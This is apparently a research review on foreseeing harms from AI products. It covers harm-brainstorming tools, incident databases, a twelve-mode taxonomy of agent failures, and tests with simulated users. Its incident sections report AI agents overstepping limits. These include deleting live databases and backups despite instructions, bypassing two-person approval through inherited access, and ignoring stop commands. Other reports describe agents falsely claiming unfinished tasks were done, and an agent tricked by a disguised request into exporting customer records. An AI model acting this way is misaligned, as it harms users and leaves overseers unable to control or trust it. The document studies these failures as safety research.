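Wang and colleagues doubt that more or better raters would solve the problem, because people judge harm according to their own experience. This is persuasive for severity, since people can reasonably differ over how bad a loss is, but how likely a harm is to happen is a matter of fact. One participant predicted that wrong summaries might damage journalists' reputations, and three raters, who were guessing, scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3.

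### Do the tools widen or narrow designers' thinking?

The Farsight results suggest that a tool can help people consider a wider range of harms, at least if they are beginners. Several participants had never tried to foresee harms before. But some said they now thought in the tool's categories of intended use, high-stakes use and misuse. Those categories help people who had none, but they might displace a better method that someone already uses. Wang's team asks whether such tools could lead people to dwell on some harms and overlook others, and Siddique raised the same worry about AI drafts in hazard analysis.

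Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people considered either a chatbot companion or software that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI tool. An early version had offered ideas unprompted, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave hints on request, grouped the team's notes and showed related incidents. Five raters then scored each item on the teams' lists.

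| Product and team | Risks listed | Plausibility (1 to 5) | Novelty (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with AI | 96 | 3.86 | 1.83 |
| Chatbot, without AI | 80 | 3.56 | 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation, with AI | 46 | 3.70 | 1.80 |
| Kidney allocation, without AI | 42 | 3.65 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the risks were significantly more plausible, probable and severe. For kidney allocation, the risks improved significantly only in being more specific to the product. Novelty did not change significantly for either.

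The researchers report that AI helped the chatbot teams list 48% more "impacts", but this figure includes benefits and remedies. Benefits more than doubled, from 29 to 68, while risks rose by a fifth. The study also compared only three chatbot teams with AI to three without, and two of each for kidney allocation, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of a difference that size.

The risks that people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. A team that relied entirely on the tool would therefore probably have produced a narrower list. Fewer than a quarter of these teams' ideas came directly from the AI, which they mostly used when they were stuck or short of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said".

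Participants who assessed the chatbot with the AI tool were less anxious afterwards than those who assessed it without the tool, and more comfortable using or recommending the chatbot (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). Some Farsight users instead felt overwhelmed, because Farsight listed harms without suggesting what to do about them, whereas the workshop tool also proposed remedies. Reassurance is welcome if the remedies work, but it could also make a team less willing to drop a bad idea.

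These studies provide little evidence about a different kind of narrowing, which would be visible only across many teams. Govers and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which generative AI made individual work more creative but reduced the variety of the work as a whole. The same could happen to lists of harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten designers working alone name six harms each, and 40 of the 60 are different. With a tool they name nine each, but only 30 of the 90 are different because the same model advises them all. Every designer has improved by the measure in the Farsight study, but the group has identified ten fewer distinct harms.

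The evidence so far favours having people think of harms themselves before they use a tool. These tools help people who would otherwise barely look for harms to consider a wider range, and the workshop participants preferred to start with their own ideas. But none of these studies randomly varied when people saw the suggestions.

### Scenarios for agents at work

A language model can also list possible harms for far more tasks than a workshop could. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. For each task, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for up to five ways a workplace agent might cause harm. They told the model to consider the agent's goals and surroundings, its interactions with people, and wider effects on organisations and society.

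The result was 8,356 scenarios. The model labelled each one by severity and by whether it arose from automation, in which the agent does the task without a worker, or augmentation, in which it helps a worker. The team sorted the scenarios into categories, five of which show how the two modes differed:

| Category | Scenarios | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions by the agent | 2,558 | 69% | 31% |
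| Erosion of workers' skills and oversight | 1,782 | 97% | 3% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 17% | 83% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 9% | 91% |
| Loss of jobs | 82 | 1% | 99% |

In these scenarios, automation mostly hurts the organisation, while augmentation mostly hurts the worker, who gradually stops checking what the agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that having a person involved does not make an agent safe. Evidence that people approve agents' requests carelessly also supports this conclusion. But the scenarios add little independent support, because part of the split follows from the definitions. If automation means that no worker takes part, there is no worker who could stop checking. La Malfa and colleagues also warn that the percentages describe the scenarios and are not estimates of how often such harms occur.

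The team asked 45 workers in ten occupations to rate the plausibility of ten scenarios each from their own line of work. The average rating was 4.03 out of 5. Everyone in an occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover about 100 scenarios, or just over 1% of the total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the full set and gave an average of 4.81.

The researchers chose a judge from a different company because models tend to favour their own output. They also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two judges rarely gave the same score, but their plausibility ratings fell in the same category (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows why this may not be strong agreement. If each judge independently called 99% of the scenarios plausible, they would agree on 98% by chance.

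Gemini's originality ratings were also much lower than the workers', at 1.80 against 2.96. The team takes this as a sign that the scenarios are well grounded, since Gemini recognised familiar patterns in them. It also suggests a weakness in using plausibility as a test, because people and models rate a harm as plausible partly when it resembles familiar ones. A ferry's movement did disable the rental cars on board, but a rater might well have given that scenario a low plausibility score before it happened.

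### Plausibility is not accuracy

None of these evaluations followed a product after release to see which of the suggested harms occurred, and no other study of generated harms appears to have done so. Later work has refined the existing measures. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) evaluates the quality of the harms that different models generate and which categories of harm they generate most often. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trains models further on harms reported in the news, then assesses their output for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. Models newer than GPT-3 would surely score better on all four measures, but a prediction that scores well can still be wrong.

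One result in the workplace study is close to a test of the generated scenarios against real events. Besides those scenarios, La Malfa's team used 222 workplace incidents from public repositories and 11 failures from a study that had tried to provoke agents into misbehaving. Some of these real cases needed a new category, "geopolitical and security risks", which included none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. The gap is understandable because the model had worked from descriptions of ordinary office tasks, but a company that relied on the generated list would have missed these risks.

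*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, though of harms that people had foreseen. It compared 2,863 risks that developers had described when publishing models on the website Hugging Face, and 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers mostly wrote about technical limits, safety and bias, which accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers emphasised risks such as effects on society and on human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups had given too little attention.

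This comparison suggests where to look for omissions, but it does not measure how well anyone predicted harms, because the risks and the incidents concern different systems and many of the incidents came first. Rao and colleagues think both groups neglected fraud and manipulation because these depend on how people behave. A tool that starts from malfunctions, such as AHA!, would tend to leave out the same harms.

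A fair test must also specify which harms a method should have caught. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares incidents with an expert ranking of security risks in language-model products. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the ranking's scope. They included discrimination by hiring tools, which is a serious harm but not a security flaw in a language model. Counting these incidents as misses would be unfair to the experts, but excluding them leaves open whether somebody should have foreseen them.

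Researchers could test tools like Farsight and AI LEGO on past cases of harm by giving them only what the designers knew before release and checking whether they identify the harm that occurred. The cases would have to be newer than the underlying model's training data, because the model might otherwise reproduce news reports about them.

The score would need to measure both the share of actual harms that were predicted and the share of predictions that came true. Suppose a tool lists 800 harms for a product, ten harms later occur, and eight of them were on the list. The tool predicted 80% of the actual harms, but only 1% of its predictions came true. A workshop that lists 20 harms and catches five of the ten has predicted only 50%, but 25% of its predictions came true, and the team could read its list in ten minutes. Which is better depends on how much time the team has and how bad the missed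 harms are. Harms that the designers prevented would also wrongly count as false alarms.

Such a test would have to compare a tool's predictions with incident reports, so a prediction could count as correct only if somebody had noticed and reported the harm. The slow loss of skill and vigilance, the second-largest category in the workplace study, might never be reported.

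## What incident records of deployed systems show

Designers who want to start from real failures can search incident repositories. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), from which Farsight draws its headlines, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC). Both contain cases that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and made public, so they are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen but poor evidence of how often it does.

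### What the repositories record

Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that the AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled partly on a public list of software security flaws that gives each flaw an identifier everyone can cite. AIID similarly gives each incident a number and collects news articles, court filings and other reports about it under that number.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for the database's editors. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm, or would much the same thing probably have happened without it? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate? If a case meets these criteria, an editor writes a summary of about 500 characters and names the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and whoever it harmed.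 The entry records what sources allege and isn't a finding of fault.

These rules leave out much that a designer would want to know. For example, if a calendar agent's own safety check stops it from deleting a patient's appointment, AIID would usually exclude the case, because its editors count a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the loss.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers controversies as well as incidents. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly asks for cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to a backlash.

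A past case helps a designer only if its lesson carries over to the new product. Suppose the calendar team finds AIID's entry on an agent that, while testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore that person's place. The team can ask what made this possible, whether its own product shares those conditions, and what would have prevented the loss. The gym agent could change a stranger's booking, and it tried an action to find out what would happen. The calendar agent can also cancel events involving other people, so the team might limit it to the user's own entries or have it practise on a copy. *RiskLens* points out that a team that rejects a precedent because its product has a safeguard the other lacked has still learned something about its own risks.

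### Twelve ways that interaction with an agent fails

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for patterns across many cases. They searched the 3,754 records that the two repositories held on 17 June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports. They dropped 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm arose outside the interaction with people, such as disputes over training data. This left 695 incidents.

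The researchers randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search found roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents and missed about 230. All 23 incidents in the sample fitted the existing categories, but a set that small could still miss a new category that made up a tenth of the missed incidents.

Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what went wrong in 200 incidents and sorted the descriptions into failure modes. The full team revised the definitions over more than 16 rounds. The final set has 12 modes, grouped into three stages adapted from existing guidelines for human-AI interaction.

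The researchers also sorted the 695 incidents by autonomy, classing 453 as low and 242 as high. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes, as in a chat. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes the results. The low-autonomy group includes many chatbots and voice assistants, which serve as a baseline.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
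|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
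| | Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
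| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from its intended role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users rely on it for support, judgement or skills | 49 | 5 |

One incident can involve several modes, so the columns add up to more than 695.

To check the coding, the two researchers independently classified 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes and 0.95 for autonomy. Raters in the Farsight study agreed far less, but they had to guess whether imagined harms were likely, which is much harder than saying what happened in a reported event. The two researchers had also helped write the definitions, so other coders might agree less.

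### How failures change as autonomy rises

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. Limited visibility, for example, kept users from seeing a single action in one low-autonomy case and a series of actions in a high-autonomy one. In the first, an Amazon Alexa recorded a Portland woman's private conversation with her husband and sent it to one of his employees. The couple found out when the recipient told them. In the second, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

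AI-driven interfaces can also act too quickly for people to intervene. Apple Intelligence, which summarises phone notifications, reported that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet taken place. Readers received the summary as soon as the software produced it, so nobody could have stopped it. A Cursor coding agent working on a routine task deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, which left the staff no time to react. Because the agent's work had several steps, its designers could have built in a pause before the deletion.

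The third pair of incidents concerns harms that were difficult to repair. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but Copilot began producing it again after three days. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, leaving the user almost nothing from which to restore the files.

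Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue from such comparisons that the form of a failure depends less on the model's ability than on how the system is configured: how much it does between the points where it involves the user, whether it involves the user before the important step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. In their example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same agent had been allowed only to report back, it would have returned a list.

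The argument is convincing for the eggs, since an agent has to be able to pay before it can buy anything. The pairs are weaker evidence, because each compares different products doing different tasks. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy cases in the later years, so some of the contrast may be between older and newer technology. The Alexa case is also an odd baseline, because the couple didn't know the device was doing anything. The researchers acknowledge that they developed the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases required no new modes.

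### What the user can know, see, stop and undo

A design team can use the 12 modes as prompts in a hazard analysis or a consequence-scanning session. For the calendar agent, they lead to questions such as these:

- What does the user know about the agent's authority? It may be able to email colleagues and cancel their events, and it may keep that permission after the task ends.
- What can the user see while it works, including instructions that are still waiting to run?
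- If the user presses stop on a phone, how many more emails go out?
- Which changes can the user undo, and who bears the loss when undoing is impossible?

The question about the phone comes from a real case. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the program OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. Her stop commands had no effect, and she had to reach her computer to end the process. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

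In many incidents, users could give a system authority but had almost no way to limit it afterwards. The controls were often all or nothing. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the feature for everyone. A German man's Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out, and he could not stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it.

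Limits that users set in advance often failed because users typed them into the same box as their instructions. The founder of one company had told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but the agent deleted the company's live database. A typed prohibition is only one of the things in a prompt that affect a language model's output. Doshi's team put its calendar rules in separate software for this reason. Designers also need to prepare for undo in advance, since a backup is useless if the agent has permission to delete it.

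Approval checkpoints would not have prevented all of these failures. People stop reading prompts they see too often, and a checkpoint can be missing from the operation that needs it. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration, and the export required no approval. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

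Safety benchmarks miss many of the failures in incident records because they typically fix the user's role and score whether the model complies with a harmful request, resists an attack or misuses a tool. In many incidents, the agent misread an ordinary instruction with no attacker involved, and the user could have caught the mistake if the interface had shown it in time. A benchmark that scores only the model's behaviour gives the same result whether or not the product has a preview, a working stop button or an undo function. Wang, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping the model and task the same, varying the configuration, and recording whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

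A long period without trouble can also be misleading. One Tesla driver had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was active for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

### Choosing precedents with RiskLens

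A team can't read thousands of incidents to find the few that matter. *RiskLens* presents a tool that ranks them for a given product. It draws on 2,034 AIAAIC incidents and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o assigns every product and incident one value in each of eight categories, such as the type of technology and the intended users. The tool then scores each incident:

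score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Here m₁ is 1 if the product and the incident match in the first category and 0 if they don't, and so on up to m₈. The term s measures how similar the two descriptions are, using embeddings. The weights β and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents. For each one, a language model writes a scenario for how it might recur in the new product and suggests remedies.

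Technology type has the largest weight of the eight categories (1.18) and interaction modality, such as text or voice, has the smallest (0.49). If an incident scores 0.30 for the calendar agent and matches it in neither category, a match in technology type would raise the score to 0.58, but one in interaction modality only to 0.41. The ranking therefore gives more weight to similar technology than to a similar way of interacting, which is a drawback for a team concerned with the interface.

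The researchers compared this ranking with one based only on the similarity of the descriptions. For 50 products not used in training, they paired the two methods' recommendations at each of the top five positions and dropped pairs in which both recommended the same incident. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant to the product's risks, and it selected the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). For example, for a digital wallet, RiskLens recommended a case in which users of Character.AI could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler method recommended a dispute over the images Adobe had used for training.

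GPT-4o had also supplied RiskLens's training labels by rating the relevance of 50,000 product–incident pairs, and training adjusted the weights to reproduce those ratings. The simpler method had no such training, so RiskLens may have done better partly because it had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings.

One researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's on 86% of them (kappa 0.71). If that sample is representative and every disagreement went against RiskLens, it would still have won about 72% of the pairs by human judgement. The ranking is therefore probably better than text similarity alone, but the sample is small and the researchers who checked the ranking had also built it.

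The same caution applies to a later result. After a user study, the team added 13 categories, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and legal jurisdiction. The expanded version was judged better than the simpler method in 91.4% of comparisons. But the team had also rewritten the judging criteria to cover similar considerations, so this percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one.

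The user study involved 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. Each diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the recommended incidents, and revised the plan if they wished. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling" and that they then found reasons for it in the sources. Another's plan began with technical risks and expanded to include ethical and governance risks.

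The study had no control group, and no independent raters scored the plans. People who spend an hour or two on a plan will probably think it has improved, with or without a tool. Like the evaluations of harm-generating tools, the study did not follow products after release. Because the incidents and products both have dates, researchers could check whether RiskLens would have pointed to a similar earlier case for products that later appeared in AIAAIC.

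### Why incident counts are not rates

It is tempting to rank risks by how often they appear in a repository. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count combines three things. Written as a formula, it is roughly

N = p × E × h

where N is the number of recorded incidents, p is the share of incidents that reach the database, E is exposure, meaning how much people use the technology, and h is the harm per use. Suppose the number of recorded incidents with email agents doubles in a year. If use of the agents quadrupled and the share reported stayed the same, then harm per use fell by half.

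Even the number of incidents depends on what one counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many conversations at once, including three based on broad accounts of a pattern. A language model estimated that the number of conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Entries rose sixfold and estimated conversations at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous the chatbots became.

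A harm has to pass six filters to enter an incident database. Somebody must detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and the database's maintainers must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. Differences at each filter compound. If 80% of one kind of harm and 50% of another pass each filter, about 26% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second reach the database. If the two kinds were equally common, the first would appear about 17 times as often.

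Incident databases most readily capture sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and company disclosures, warns that the databases' reliance on media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. This bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, but individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

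Slow harms are the hardest to find in incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that dependency and subtle persuasion are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. For example, a teenager who loses sleep for a year because of a video feed would be unlikely to appear in these records. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

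Loss of skill was a common theme in the workplace scenarios that a language model generated for La Malfa's team, but only five of the 695 real incidents involved dependency of any kind at high autonomy. Neither collection can be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the model could describe a gradual decline as easily as a crash, whereas journalists need an event to report.

Repositories also contain little about successful safeguards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compiles 487 records of agent failures, notes that people seldom report controls that work. A designer can learn from these records that a stop button failed, but not how often similar buttons prevented a loss.

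The entries also often lack details about the interface. Wang, Xiao and colleagues write that neither AIID nor AIAAIC records the agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who bore it. This is partly too strong, because AIID's editors name the harmed parties, and an earlier comparison of the repositories, *Why We Need to Know More*, lists "level of autonomy" among AIID's fields, though the main fields in the current editors' guide do not include it. Adding fields would help only if the news reports behind the entries contained the facts. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records, and the sources give too little information about its authority and whether its actions were reversible.

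New products have the fewest precedents. In the RiskLens data, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products listed up to October 2024 and 18% of those added afterwards. The ranker, which had learned its weights from the earlier group, still won 128 of 150 comparisons on the later products, again with GPT-4o as the judge, but it can only select from incidents that have already happened. Reports can also lag events by days to months, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, such as two calendar agents negotiating over the same hour. A team that finds no precedent for its product should not treat this as evidence of safety.

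### Complaints on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched Reddit for harms that repositories miss, because people often describe problems online that no journalist covers. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to select the posts that described harm or distress connected with AI, about 575,000 in total. They did not use comments, because their data included only some of them.

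The model then extracted short phrases from the posts, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones. It built a classification with 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the 20,000 most common phrases, without being given an existing list of harms. The researchers then compared the result with an expert list of 24 kinds of risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power.

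The posts also described harms that the expert list lacked. About 8,500 expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Nothing had malfunctioned, so a team looking only for failures would probably have missed this harm. Possible remedies include advance notice and a way for users to save their conversations.

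Posts about agents rose steeply in early 2026. One user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away. Others described agents that reported success on tasks they had not completed, including one that repeatedly told a user a system was "fully set up" when part of it did not exist. These accounts add to the evidence that users have limited visibility into what agents do, and they suggest that a confident but false progress report can leave users worse off than no report.

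This evidence is plentiful but noisy. Two researchers checked 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 35 were about AI harm, which implies that around 170,000 of all 575,000 selected posts were not. Only one of the rejected posts was relevant, so the researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample. But the model rejected far more posts than it selected. If one in 50 of some five million rejected posts was relevant, it missed about 100,000 and found closer to 80% of all relevant posts. That estimate rests on a single post, so the true figure could be quite different.

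Many of the selected posts also describe minor problems. User frustration, the largest category, applied to 45% of the selected posts, and much of it concerned routine faults. The posts describe fears as well as losses, and it is not yet known whether rising anxiety about a harm is an early sign of that harm.

Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. Rowe and colleagues therefore do not treat the posts as a measure of public concern. They suggest applying the same method to other sources, such as support tickets and app reviews, which a design team could collect for an earlier version of its product or for a competitor's.

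Posts can reveal some slow harms earlier than news reports, because people can describe growing dependent on a chatbot before any crisis occurs. But more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing, so harms to indirect stakeholders remain hard to find. Someone who loses a place on a gym's waitlist may complain about the gym without learning that an agent was involved.

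## Simulated users and test environments for single agents

Simulation lets a team observe a product before anyone depends on it, whereas incident records and complaints come from products already in use. Language models can play the future users, or an agent can do its job in a mock environment with stand-in files, accounts and messages. The main difficulty is validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure and its results carry over to real use.

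### Filling a forum before anyone joins

Online forums are hard to test because ten friendly volunteers don't behave like thousands of strangers. In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Park, Morris and colleagues used GPT-3 to supply the strangers. Their tool, SimReddit, fills an imitation of a Reddit forum. The designer describes the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten typical members, and the tool does the rest:

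1. GPT-3 turns the ten members into a thousand, each with a name and a short description, such as a college student or a troll.
2. It writes the opening posts. Each prompt describes one member and repeats the forum's purpose and rules.
3. It adds replies. After each message, a random draw decides whether the conversation continues, with a chance of around 65% and a limit of about eight replies. Half the time a new member answers, and otherwise someone already in the conversation does.

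The rules influence the simulated members but don't force them to comply. In an art forum with no rules, a member described as a bully called impressionist painters "melancholic idiots". After the designer added the rule "be kind", the same bully expressed only mild dislike of them.

Designers can also ask "what if?" about a single conversation. They select a comment and either specify who answers it or write a moderator's warning themselves, and GPT-3 continues the conversation. One designer tried threatening to block a troll who had mocked a beginner, and ran the simulation three times. In one run the troll apologised, and the designer decided to be lenient. In another the troll called the community a joke, which the designer decided called for a permanent ban. In the third the troll insisted that the comment was true, which the designer decided called for a temporary ban.

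Park's team evaluated the tool with readers and with designers. For the test with readers, they chose 50 real forums that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model could not have memorised them, and generated an imitation of each from its purpose and rules. Participants saw one real and one imitation conversation and had to pick the real one. They were wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 32% when paid crowd workers had written the imitations, and 21% when GPT-3 had not received the forum's description.

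Readers therefore often could not tell simulated conversations from real ones, but they were judging one conversation at a time. Every post in a simulated forum could be believable and the simulation could still miss the dispute that later splits the real forum. Because the 50 forums already existed, the researchers could have checked whether the forums' actual disputes appeared in the simulation, but they did not. They stress that the tool shows possible outcomes and does not predict which will occur.

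The 16 designers each used SimReddit to plan a forum they wanted to create. All of them saw something they had not expected, and 15 revised their design. One had planned a list of events in Pittsburgh and found simulated members looking for friends to go with. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, read a simulated post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realised that moderators would have to watch for organised propaganda. Some participants recalled that in their earlier communities they had written rules only after harm had occurred. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the designers would have learned as much by spending the same amount of time reading posts from a similar real forum.

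Park and colleagues warn that designers may gain false confidence when a problem doesn't appear in the simulation. GPT-3 learned from online discussions that had already silenced many women and members of minorities, so a simulated forum may leave out their needs too.

*Prototyping Digital Social Spaces through Metaphor-Driven Design* (Hong, Di Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent system that lets future users design a social network by describing their ideal one as a place, such as a personal bar or an energetic ballpark. The software translated each description into features, such as small chats for the bar and several public feeds for the ballpark, and added simulated members. Participants found a space authentic when its flow of content, its messages and the visibility of its members' identities matched what they had in mind. Checking for this match is a good test of whether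 the software understood them but a poor test for harm, which often comes from behaviour they had not imagined.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Tests of agents now commonly use simulated users, although *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found few direct comparisons between simulated users and real people. Two larger comparisons appeared in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings or handles shop orders, and a language model normally plays the customer.

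Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and, separately, 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. The models tended to give all the necessary details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they were more likely to try another approach than to complain. A team anticipating harm needs simulated customers who are curt, leave out details and complain about mistakes. If a language model plays the parent in the pharmacy example, it may well volunteer the child's age and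 weight, and the test will then miss the mistaken adult dose that the pharmacist foresaw.

A stronger model does not reliably solve this. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not tend to behave more like people. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues also told one model how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

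Success is hard to measure automatically. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. When a language model rated the conversations, it gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again.

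Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, therefore compared simulated and real customers at six levels of task difficulty:

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On some moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with Americans. If the two levels have equal weight, the averages are only 4.9 points apart (30% and 34.9%), but the error is 25.9 points. The error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

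Part of this error probably arises because the researchers sorted the tasks into levels by the results of five simulated runs. An agent that completes a task a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, so the tasks in the 0% group would probably have scored above zero in another round of simulation too.

The differences between groups of people do not have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. Younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between those of the two American dialect groups of the same age, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulated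 users also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less well, with an error of 20.3 points against 11.7. A team that tested only with simulated customers would have missed that the agent serves some customers worse than others, which is itself a harm.

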